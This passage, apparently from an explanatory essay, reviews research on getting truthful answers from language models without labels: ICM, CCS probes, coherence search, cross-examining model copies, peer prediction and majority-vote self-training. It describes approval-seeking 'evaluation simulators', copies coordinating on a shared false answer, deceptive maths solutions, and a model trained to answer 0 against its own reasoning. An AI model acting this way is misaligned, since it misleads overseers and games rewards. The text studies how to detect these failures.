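3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent alternatives for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
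4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T).

The algorithm repeats the last three steps many times. T starts at 10 and falls during the search, so the algorithm accepts harmful changes less and less often. Accepting some of them early helps it escape a set of labels that no single change would improve. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, and final accuracy dropped only moderately.

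They then trained Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the models' accuracy on new examples and includes the best CCS probe.

| Task | Correct labels | Human annotators' labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | – | 90.9% | 63.0% |
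| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | – | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% | – |

These results are impressive for a method that sees no correct answers, and the researchers were suspicious enough to have a colleague reproduce them independently with different code. In the third row, though, a majority vote of four people decided which reply was correct. ICM predicted that vote better than training on one annotator's labels did, but the vote is still a measure of approval.

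The blog task is the best evidence that ICM does more than reproduce ordinary human opinion. Five annotators labelled pairs of posts, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. A model that had learned to imitate them would have scored about the same, far below ICM's 79.7%. However, the posts themselves contained the evidence needed to do better, so an idealised evaluator who read them and knew as much as the model about how men and women write would also have done well. The result therefore doesn't distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator.

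Wen and colleagues also tested the method without its logical rules. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the algorithm almost always collapsed into giving every claim the same label, which is highly predictable but useless. They conclude that the rules mainly prevent such collapses and that mutual predictability explains most of the method's success.

Mutual predictability depends on which concepts are natural to the model. The researchers tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This rule is simple and consistent, but it is unrelated to the model's concept of good poetry, and ICM did no better than chance. If the model's most natural concept of "correct" is "what a careful reader would accept", the search would find that concept instead of truth.

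In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used a scaled-up version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. This approach is attractive to anyone worried about approval-seeking, because no person's mistakes in judging those comparisons entered the reward. But the researchers graded both assistants with another reward model, so the scores are only indirect evidence of whether the assistants told the truth.

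### When something else is more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), argues that the usual test datasets make these methods look better than they are, because in most of them the feature most prominent to the model is whether a claim is true. The researchers built datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth.

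They ran CCS and PCA probes directly, mostly on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They didn't run ICM, which takes a lot of compute. Instead they used bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then relabels them over several rounds with its previous labels shown as worked examples. Earlier work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's, but it doesn't use ICM's scoring rule or search, so its failures are only indirect evidence about ICM. They also tested a probe trained with correct labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would work on harder questions.

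The first test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers picked one solution at random and added a remark that a professor had given its answer. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Agreement with an authority interfered most with the search for truth, and of the three distractions it is also the closest to what an approval-seeking model would track.

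The second test used political statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed political leaning, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels still followed political leaning more closely than the fact-checkers' ratings. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many PCA probes.

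Something similar happened when the methods were used to label which online comments were sexually explicit. Most produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting was the only exception, which is mildly encouraging for ICM.

Even without a distracting feature, an unsupervised method can fail because of what its training examples contain. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% harmless. They scored each method by how often it ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The probe trained on the easy number task scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

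They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions middling scores. The researchers measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths. Close to 100% would be ideal, and 50% would mean that a method was as decisive about the opinions as about the maths. No method reached 60%, although some were good at judging the maths.

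They tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 different probes into an ensemble. If truth isn't the most prominent feature in a model, it may be the second or the tenth, so a large set of probes might include it. One version is a vote in which each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 if it doesn't. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy labelled task. The second remedy was to train a single probe on the CCS losses and the easy task at once. Some of these variants resisted particular distractions, but none was reliable across all the tests. If most of the probes track the professor's opinion, the voting ensemble will too, because a vote strengthens whatever most of the probes have in common.

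An 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and truth may be more prominent in larger ones. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test any method that retrains the model on its own labels, which is how ICM got its best results. But as they point out, people most need these methods when they have no correct answers, so with a model of any size they would not notice that a method had found something other than truth.

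### Coherence measured against a model's knowledge

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give the best defence of searching for coherent answers. They measure coherence by the probability a pretrained model assigns to the whole set of answers, rather than by the absence of contradictions. Because the pretrained model has learned a great deal about the world, they reject the idea that the search will settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory.

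For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the coherence is

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

where the probabilities come from the pretrained model, which they call the prior. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together. With its sign reversed, it is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in the most efficient code based on the prior. ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative, except that it predicts each label from all the others and not just from the earlier ones.

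In their example, someone says which sauce they put on burgers and which on fries. The chance that they use mayonnaise on both is 30%. Every other combination with a real chance has a probability of 17.5%, including mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. The coherence of mayonnaise on both is log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, higher than the −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Yet mustard is the more likely answer for burgers alone (35% against 30%), and so is ketchup for fries. Mustard and ketchup is therefore the better guess for getting as many answers right as possible on average, even though mayonnaise on both, the most coherent pair, is more likely to be entirely right.

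Under this definition, a conspiracy theory usually scores badly even if its parts fit together, because it conflicts with thousands of things the model has read. Qiu and colleagues add that stronger reasoning models should also detect conflicts that aren't obvious from the text. This is a good answer to the claim that consistency can't favor one coherent story over another. In the harmlessness example, the prior separated the two mirror-image sets of labels.

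#### What the theorem requires

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem concerns a mixed problem in which some questions have correct labels and others don't. The procedure picks the set of answers that does best on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of bits the answers need. The theorem gives a lower limit on the accuracy of the result. That limit is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers, as judged by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation to that distribution anyone can obtain.

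The limit holds with probability 1 − δ, and the theorem applies only if δ is small enough that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average number of bits the answers need. If they need 100 bits, δ must be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is about one in 10³⁰. The guarantee is therefore about extremely unlucky outcomes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring such a small δ is a strong assumption, that a method with the best worst-case limit may not be the best in practice, and that they haven't compared it with other methods.

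A simpler result in the same paper shows why the prior matters. Suppose the true answers take B bits to encode under the prior. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least 1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where N is the number of labelled questions. If B is 100 and δ is 1%, this lower bound is about 80% with 10,000 labels and 35% with 1,000, but 400 labels guarantee nothing. The less likely the true answers are under the pretrained model, the more labels are needed for the same guarantee.

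The labelled questions must also be a random sample of all questions. This is the hardest requirement to meet when an evaluator can't check the model's answers, because they can label only the easier questions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that when the unlabelled questions are unrelated to the labelled ones, the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large.

#### Their experiments

In one experiment on deception, GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, either honestly or with instructions to be incorrect but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters rated the deceptive solutions as more probable than the honest ones when it considered each solution separately. When it saw the solutions in a group together, the honest ones gained more probability than the deceptive ones, so a weak model could use this difference to detect deception that had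 fooled it when it judged solutions separately.

The experiment by Qiu and colleagues doesn't establish their inference that making answers plausible across many related cases amounts to telling the truth. As they describe them, the instructions required GPT-5 to make its solutions convincing but didn't require its errors to agree across problems, so the deceptive groups of solutions weren't consistent false positions. They also say that the result may not extend to a model trained to deceive.

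In another experiment, repeatedly resampling a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to make them fit together raised its accuracy on maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems outside the search, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. So searching for coherent answers can improve accuracy where the model already has some grasp of the subject.

In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, then resampled its answers 2,048 times to make each fit with the rest. The emotional answers barely changed, while the science answers came to resemble them. The model eventually called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the set-up in which this effect was clearest, and they measured style, not correctness. Still, the answers became more alike for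 reasons unrelated to the science.

They also compared different priors. As the models grew, coherence under a pretrained model tracked the quality of other systems' answers better than coherence under a model trained with human feedback did. But they measured quality with a ranking based on people's votes, so the experiment again compares coherence with approval. This limits its value as a warning against using an approval-trained model as the prior.

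### Common falsehoods and unknown facts

The defence covers only some common falsehoods. People often write that a broken mirror brings bad luck, but they also write that this is a superstition, so a pretrained model can learn both the myth and that it is false. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA suggests that a coherence search can use this knowledge, though Wen and colleagues couldn't rule out that the training text included the test's answers.

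The problem is worse when few people have written the correction. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. For a model trained only on medical writing from before then, that explanation would probably have fit the rest of the training data far better than bacterial infection, which turned out to cause most ulcers. The theorem requires an approximation of what is correct. A pretrained model approximates what people write, which is close to what is correct only on subjects where people mostly write the truth.

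Qiu and colleagues reply that mistaken ideologies usually turn out to conflict with new observations. Their example is the moral defence of slavery, which conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. Like BonJour's reply to the alternative-systems objection, this reply depends on new input, which a search over a fixed set of answers doesn't receive.

They also state a condition for success: the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior, though it needn't be the most likely answer to every question. This condition is too weak to protect against a popular falsehood. Suppose a prior gives a 60% probability to a set of answers based on a myth, gives 20% to the true set, and splits the other 20% equally among 1,000 other sets. The true set takes 2.3 bits to encode and the average draw takes 3.4, so the condition holds. But the myth takes only 0.7 bits,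 so the search selects it unless there are enough labels to outweigh it. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the prior and the labels are enough to single out the truth.

A coherence search can find facts that no human knows when they follow from patterns the model has learned. The model in the blog experiment recognised signs of authorship that the annotators missed, and similar searches might find a diagnosis that doctors have overlooked. But a pretrained model had no training data about the tank at one remote pumping station, so it has little basis for ranking the true answer sheet above one that wrongly lists the tank as full.

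A search for consistency may even select the false version. In the laboratory example, suppose the prior is conditioned on the month's other three results (4, 5 and 5 micrograms of lead per litre) and assigns a probability of 1 in 8 to the false report of 6 and 1 in 128 to the true level of 14. The false report then takes 3 bits to encode and the true one 7, so the version in which the water is safe is the more coherent. Asking about the instrument reading, the diluted sample and the monthly average doesn't narrow the gap, because each follows from the lead level in both versions and so adds no bits to either.

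## How separate copies can agree on an answer without tracking truth

An examiner can also ask several copies of a model the same question and compare their answers. The copies share the same parameters, but none of them sees another's conversation. Police similarly interview suspects separately, because suspects who lie have to invent the same story for their accounts to match, whereas truthful suspects only have to describe the same events.

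In the laboratory example, a model could explain away a high lead reading by blaming a contaminated bottle or a badly calibrated instrument. If one copy blames the bottle and another blames the instrument, the examiner catches a contradiction. Human suspects usually have to agree on a story in advance, but two copies of a model learned from the same text and the same rewards, so they may come up with the same excuse without any contact.

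### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two sources each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and are right in 64/68, or about 94%, of those. Two copies that always make the same mistakes agree on everything but are still right only 80% of the time, so asking the second copy adds no information.

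Real copies fall somewhere in between. This table assumes that they behave identically on some share of the questions and independently on the rest:

| Questions on which the copies behave identically | How often they agree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% |
| Half | 84% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

As the copies become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The examiner can't tell which row applies from the rate of agreement alone, because two independent sources that are each right 98.4% of the time would also agree on about 97% of questions.

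Copies of a language model give different answers mainly because they generate words partly at random. Asking several copies can therefore correct an error that appears in only some attempts, but not the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

### Why copies might agree on a wrong answer

Suppose two copies review the software release whose tests never ran the faulty code, and both answer that there is no fault. There are at least three possible explanations:

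- **Shared error:** neither copy noticed the untested code.
- **Shared prediction:** both noticed it, but each gave the answer it predicted the evaluator would expect.
- **Deliberate coordination:** both noticed it, but each answered "no fault" because it expected the other to do so and wanted the answers to match.

The strongest evidence is for shared errors, which also occur between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 on a résumé-rating task. Models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so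 replacing weak models with better ones may make their answers less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, two models with independent errors would pick the same one only a third of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

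Shared errors can also make it harder for one model to correct another. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), if two sources have the same error rate, a model is misled more by the one whose errors match its own. Those wrong answers are already plausible to the model, so it is more likely to adopt them. This applies to a copy reviewing another copy's work, since the two share errors.

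The evidence for shared prediction is indirect. Harris and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to adjust its answers to a description of its evaluator. If one copy can predict the evaluator's verdict, another copy with the same information usually can too. Copies should agree especially easily on an idealised evaluator's verdict, because careful reasoning from fixed evidence leaves less room for them to differ than a real person's moods and slips do. But Harris and colleagues didn't measure agreement between copies, so their experiment doesn't show how much agreement in today's models comes from shared prediction.

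To coordinate deliberately, each copy must also predict which answer the others will give and choose its own answer because of that prediction.

### Focal answers

People can agree on an answer without communicating, as the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, trying to match a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 of 42 chose heads. When he asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no arrangements, a majority chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. A focal answer is one that each person picks because they expect the other to pick it.

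People who choose the same thing may share a preference. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in 1994 by asking some people to name anything they liked and paying others to match a partner. When asked for a colour, the first group most often chose blue, while the group paid to match most often chose red. The reward changed people's answers, although nobody had told them which colour to choose.

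Researchers have proposed different accounts of how people find focal answers. A person might guess what their partner would pick if the partner gave it little thought, then pick the same. Or both might look for the rule that would work best if they both followed it. Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested these explanations in 2010. Their first experiment supported one and their second supported the other, so people probably use both.

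*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gave games of this kind to more than 20 language models and compared their choices with people's. The tasks included standard coordination games, games with competing interests, and realistic scenarios such as search and rescue. These tasks tested whether models can coordinate when the situation calls for it. Showing that copies coordinate on a false answer to an ordinary factual question would take a different experiment, in which nobody tells them that matching matters.

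The true answer is often also the one that copies expect each other to give. If two copies can both multiply 17 by 24, each should expect the other to answer 408. When the truth is hard to find, a widely accepted falsehood is a safer way to agree, because a copy that has noticed something unusual can't be sure that the others noticed it too.

### A game that pays for matching

Suppose two copies answer a yes-or-no question separately, and each receives a reward of 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. Each can work out the right answer with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. If both report honestly, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their average reward is 0.82. If each instead gives the answer it can expect the other to give, their answers always match and the average reward is 1, whether or not the answer is true.

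Honest reporting can still be stable, meaning that neither copy gains by switching alone. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and a copy's own work points to "yes". If the other copy is honest, answering "yes" matches it 82% of the time, while answering "no" matches it only 18%.

Honesty stops being the better strategy once enough copies are expected to give the focal answer. Suppose the focal answer is "no", and let f be the probability that the other copy gives it regardless of its evidence. A copy whose evidence points to "yes" then has an expected reward of 0.82 × (1 − f) for answering "yes" and f + 0.18 × (1 − f) for answering "no". Once f exceeds about 39%, answering "no" has the higher expected reward, even though the copy has good evidence for "yes".

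The software example shows why a test of agreement could favour the wrong model. Suppose each honest copy independently has a 70% chance of noticing that the tests never ran the relevant code, and reports a fault only if it notices. Two honest copies will both report the fault 49% of the time and both miss it 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. Two evaluation simulators will always answer that there is no fault, so they agree in 100% of cases while always being wrong.

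If the copies had no randomness and received identical questions, their answers would always match, whether or not they were true. Honest and dishonest models would both earn the full reward, so the reward would favour neither.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists face the same problem when they want honest product reviews or survey answers and can't check them. In peer prediction, each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts someone else's. The designer sets the payments so that each person earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. But there are usually other equilibria, where nobody gains by changing their answer alone. In an uninformative equilibrium, everyone gives the same report regardless of what they know.

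Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a peer-prediction scheme with online workers in 2014 and found that the participants reached an equilibrium by coordinating on uninformative answers. Most participants were honest when their pay didn't depend on matching anyone, so the scheme reduced honesty even though it was meant to encourage it.

The method can still be useful for scoring models that haven't learned to exploit it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to compare versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the only "expert" in the scoring. Larger versions scored higher on average across 85 subject areas, and accuracy tended to be higher in the areas with higher scores. Training Llama on the peer-prediction reward seemed to change it little, which the researchers took as a sign that the scores work on ordinary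 models. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about a capable model that has learned which answers its peers will give.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to remove the advantage of giving the expected answer. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

- information score: log(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share for that answer)
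- prediction score: α × Σ (actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)), summed over the possible answers

The average in the first part is a geometric mean, and α sets the weight of the second part. The prediction score is zero when the prediction is exact and negative otherwise.

The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of respondents report a fault and everyone predicted 25%. Those who report it score log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while those who don't score log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Someone who has noticed a fault has a reason to think others noticed it too, and should expect people who missed it to underestimate how many people noticed it. So they have a reason to report it even if they expect to be in the minority.

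Suppose everyone answers "no fault" and predicts that everyone else will. The information score is log(1/1) = 0, and so is the prediction score. Honest respondents with different evidence get a positive information score on average, so agreeing on a focal answer no longer gives the highest information score. But this advantage doesn't carry over to the group's total score when α is 1, because all respondents' total scores then always sum to zero. As a group, they score no higher by being honest than by giving a focal answer.

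*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses Prelec's score to train language models against sycophancy, with 64 respondents in each group. It restates his result that an honest respondent's average information score equals the extra information their evidence provides about the state of the world, once another respondent's evidence is known. If all the copies have the same evidence, this extra information is zero, so the method has limited value for copies.

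Swapping "yes" and "no" in both the answers and the predictions also leaves every score unchanged. Even when the serum works as intended, it only encourages respondents to report what they believe. If every copy believes that the release has no fault, they can all answer honestly and still be wrong.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Several research groups have trained models on a reward very close to the matching game. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. This works when correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer is the most common. But if 45% of the attempts share one wrong answer, that answer is treated as correct and the reward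 makes it more common.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Each update used 32 attempts at each of 16 problems. They trained the model on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on competition problems outside those sets.

Early in training, the model became up to about twice as accurate on these tests as before, whichever of the three training sets it used. On two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched that of training with the correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training with the correct answers. So agreement can carry a good deal of information about truth.

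On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. At the same time, the rate of agreement and the measured distance between the trained model and the original both jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found what looked like random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets after the model had gone through it more than twice.

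The reward depends on whether the copies' answers match, not on the question, so they can earn the maximum by giving one fixed answer to everything. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example of a model that would satisfy a majority vote by answering "0" to every maths problem.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed a model doing exactly this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, taking the majority of 16 attempts as the correct answer. Its accuracy improved for a while and then fell after about 500 updates. By update 846, it was giving the same final answer to unrelated problems:

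| Problem | Result in the model's reasoning | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water for a given concentration | 68.4 g (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| The maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction of strength k | τ₀/k (correct) | 0 | 1 |

In both cases, the model worked out the right result and then answered 0. The reward depended only on the final answer, which may be why training changed the answer and left the reasoning mostly intact. Every attempt gave the same answer, so comparing the copies would have shown perfect agreement.

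This example shows that training can lead a model to report something other than what it has worked out, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. The researchers rewarded the model for agreeing with its other copies, and the training algorithm strengthened whatever produced agreement. The model didn't need to think about those copies or about anyone reading its answers. The reward also didn't come from human approval, so the experiment is best read as showing what a reward for matching answers can produce.

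It is also a crude failure. A negation check would catch it, because the model would give a probability of 0 to both an event and its opposite. Adding such checks to the reward would rule out this shortcut, but the copies could still agree on a coherent falsehood that each of them can work out separately.

Agreement can also stop tracking accuracy without such an obvious breakdown. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The share of attempts that agreed with the majority rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training with the correct answers. Once agreement reached its ceiling under majority-vote training, accuracy stopped improving too. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper limit,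 since that model had seen the answers to the test, but the gap shows that many answers were still wrong after the attempts had come to agree.

### Why majority votes often work

Majority-vote training works surprisingly well, given that for any one question it can only reinforce the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer the best explanation so far. Each training update combines the effects of many questions on the same parameters. At normal batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote on one question therefore does little harm if the votes on the other questions push the model in a useful direction.

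In a batch of questions given to Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update from the whole batch still raised the expected rate of correct answers on 82% of those 76, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong votes.

Whether errors cancel depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the correct update and a sideways part that misdirects training. If R is the size of the sideways part relative to the correct update, then

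R² = ε × (sₑ²/s₉²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ₉)

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong votes. For each question, sₑ is the typical size of the sideways error and s₉ is the typical size of the correct push. ρₑ measures how much the errors on different questions point in the same direction, and ρ₉ measures the same for the correct pushes. A value of 0 means there is no shared direction across questions.

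Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, individual errors are as large as the correct pushes, and ρ₉ is 0.02, close to the value they measured on questions with a correct majority. The formula then gives these values of R:

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0) | Errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 22% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 30% |

As the number of questions grows, unrelated errors almost disappear, but errors that share a direction never fall below 30% of the correct update. On Qwen3-4B, the measured errors were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. Across five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within the margin of error.

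Mistakes that follow the same rule on every question do far more damage than a larger number of scattered ones. In a further experiment, researchers reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards at random, and the direction of the update stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the direction was lost.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge limits to this explanation. It compares single updates, and the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead even though the two kinds of update agreed at every point in training they examined. They expect majority votes to fail on widely held misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until the errors accumulate. Answering 0 to everything also looks like an error with a shared direction, since every question then reinforces the same behaviour. An evaluator's predictable blind spot could have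 the same effect. If copies tend to overlook whatever the tests didn't cover, their wrong votes on many software questions will push in the same direction.

### Making agreement harder to fake

Requiring agreement between different versions of a question can make majority-vote training more stable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, reworded each maths problem without changing its mathematical content. The model answered both versions many times, and the majority answer to each version served as the correct answer for the other. A shortcut that depended on the wording of one version would therefore earn less reward.

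Training was more stable than with ordinary majority votes, and the average results were better. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four maths tests, before training and after training with each kind of reward:

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote | Agreement across versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| GSM8K | 27.8% | 87.3% | 89.8% | 93.7% |
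| AMC | 20.9% | 54.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 3.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 15.1% |

Agreement across versions beat ordinary majority voting on three of the tests and was slightly worse on the hardest one. On GSM8K, it also beat training with the correct answers. Rewording makes the shortcut harder to learn, but the reward still allows it. A model can still earn full reward by answering 0 to both versions or by having the same false belief about both.

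Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the votes from a slowly updated copy of the model, so that the model had less influence over the answers it was trained to match. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model before training. This made training more stable, with accuracy similar to the standard method. The fixed votes still contain the original model's mistakes, but the model being trained can't make a new answer count as correct by giving it more often.

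Another remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point. A further remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by true accuracy or by how strongly the attempts agreed. The model then continued to improve through three passes over the data. Both remedies are less useful when the questions that matter are too hard for anyone to check.

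The effect of majority-vote training also depends on whether the model's reasoning supports its answers before training begins. Of the models Rahman and colleagues first tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved. They then trained a general 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text and worked solutions, after which majority-vote training improved its results. Preparing it with the final solutions but not the reasoning did not have this effect.

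The reward can take the reasoning into account. The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* checks whether each step makes the model's final answer more likely than the rival answers from its other attempts. A solution that pointed to 68.4 g until the last line and then answered 0 should score badly if another attempt answered 68.4. If all the attempts answer 0, there is no rival answer, so the method can't detect the mismatch.

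A penalty for too little variety addresses that case more directly. Yang, Xia and colleagues gave less weight to questions on which the attempts produced very few different answers. Together with a better way of counting votes, this raised average accuracy on three maths tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. Such a penalty can't distinguish a model that has settled on a shortcut from one that has learned the right answer, since both give the same answer every time.

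All these methods reduce the model's control over the reward, but most still derive the reward from the model's own answers. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence.

### Selecting reporters that agree

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed training many reporters from different random starting points or on different data, then keeping those that agree with the rest. They hoped honest reporters would agree because they describe the same world, while dishonest ones would each be wrong in a different way.

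The center objected that this can help only if some reporters are already honest, and that producing even one honest reporter would achieve most of the goal. It also pointed out that if training favours a particular kind of human simulator, selecting for agreement will favour that kind even more.

Suppose two of ten reporters are honest and the other eight simulate the same evaluator. When asked about the software release, each simulator agrees with seven of the other nine reporters, while each honest reporter agrees with only one. Selection by agreement would keep the simulators and discard both honest reporters. If eight were honest and two were simulators, it would discard the simulators instead, so developers would need to know which kind their training usually produces before relying on this method.

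## Which added evidence separates approval-seeking from truth-tracking

Choosing reporters that agree with one another helps only if most of them are already honest. To find out whether they are, developers need evidence that depends on the facts as well as on the model's other answers. Forecasting is a good place to start, because developers can eventually compare the forecasts with the outcomes and check whether the consistent forecasters were also accurate.

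### A large test on forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built an automated version of the 2023 forecasting checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles. They used 1,000 of the generated questions to compare consistency with accuracy. News articles usually report things that happened, so nearly all questions taken straight from them would have the answer "yes". To avoid this, the researchers had the model change key names in some questions while keeping the theme. All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended.

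Another model combined these questions into logically related sets, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". It scored 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200 for each check. This removed unrelated pairs, such as the value of SpaceX and the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A final step rejected sets whose questions didn't have the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered every question separately, and the researchers tested the answers against ten rules.

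The score for a consistency violation is the largest profit an imaginary trader can guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices. A trader who moves a price from a to p earns log(p/a) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. The trader's best move is to bring both prices to 0.555:

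- if the event happens: log(0.555/0.7) + log(0.555/0.4) = 0.095
- if it doesn't: log(0.445/0.3) + log(0.445/0.6) = 0.095

The score is therefore 0.095. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they score 0.057, because the same gap matters more when a forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

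### Did consistency predict accuracy?

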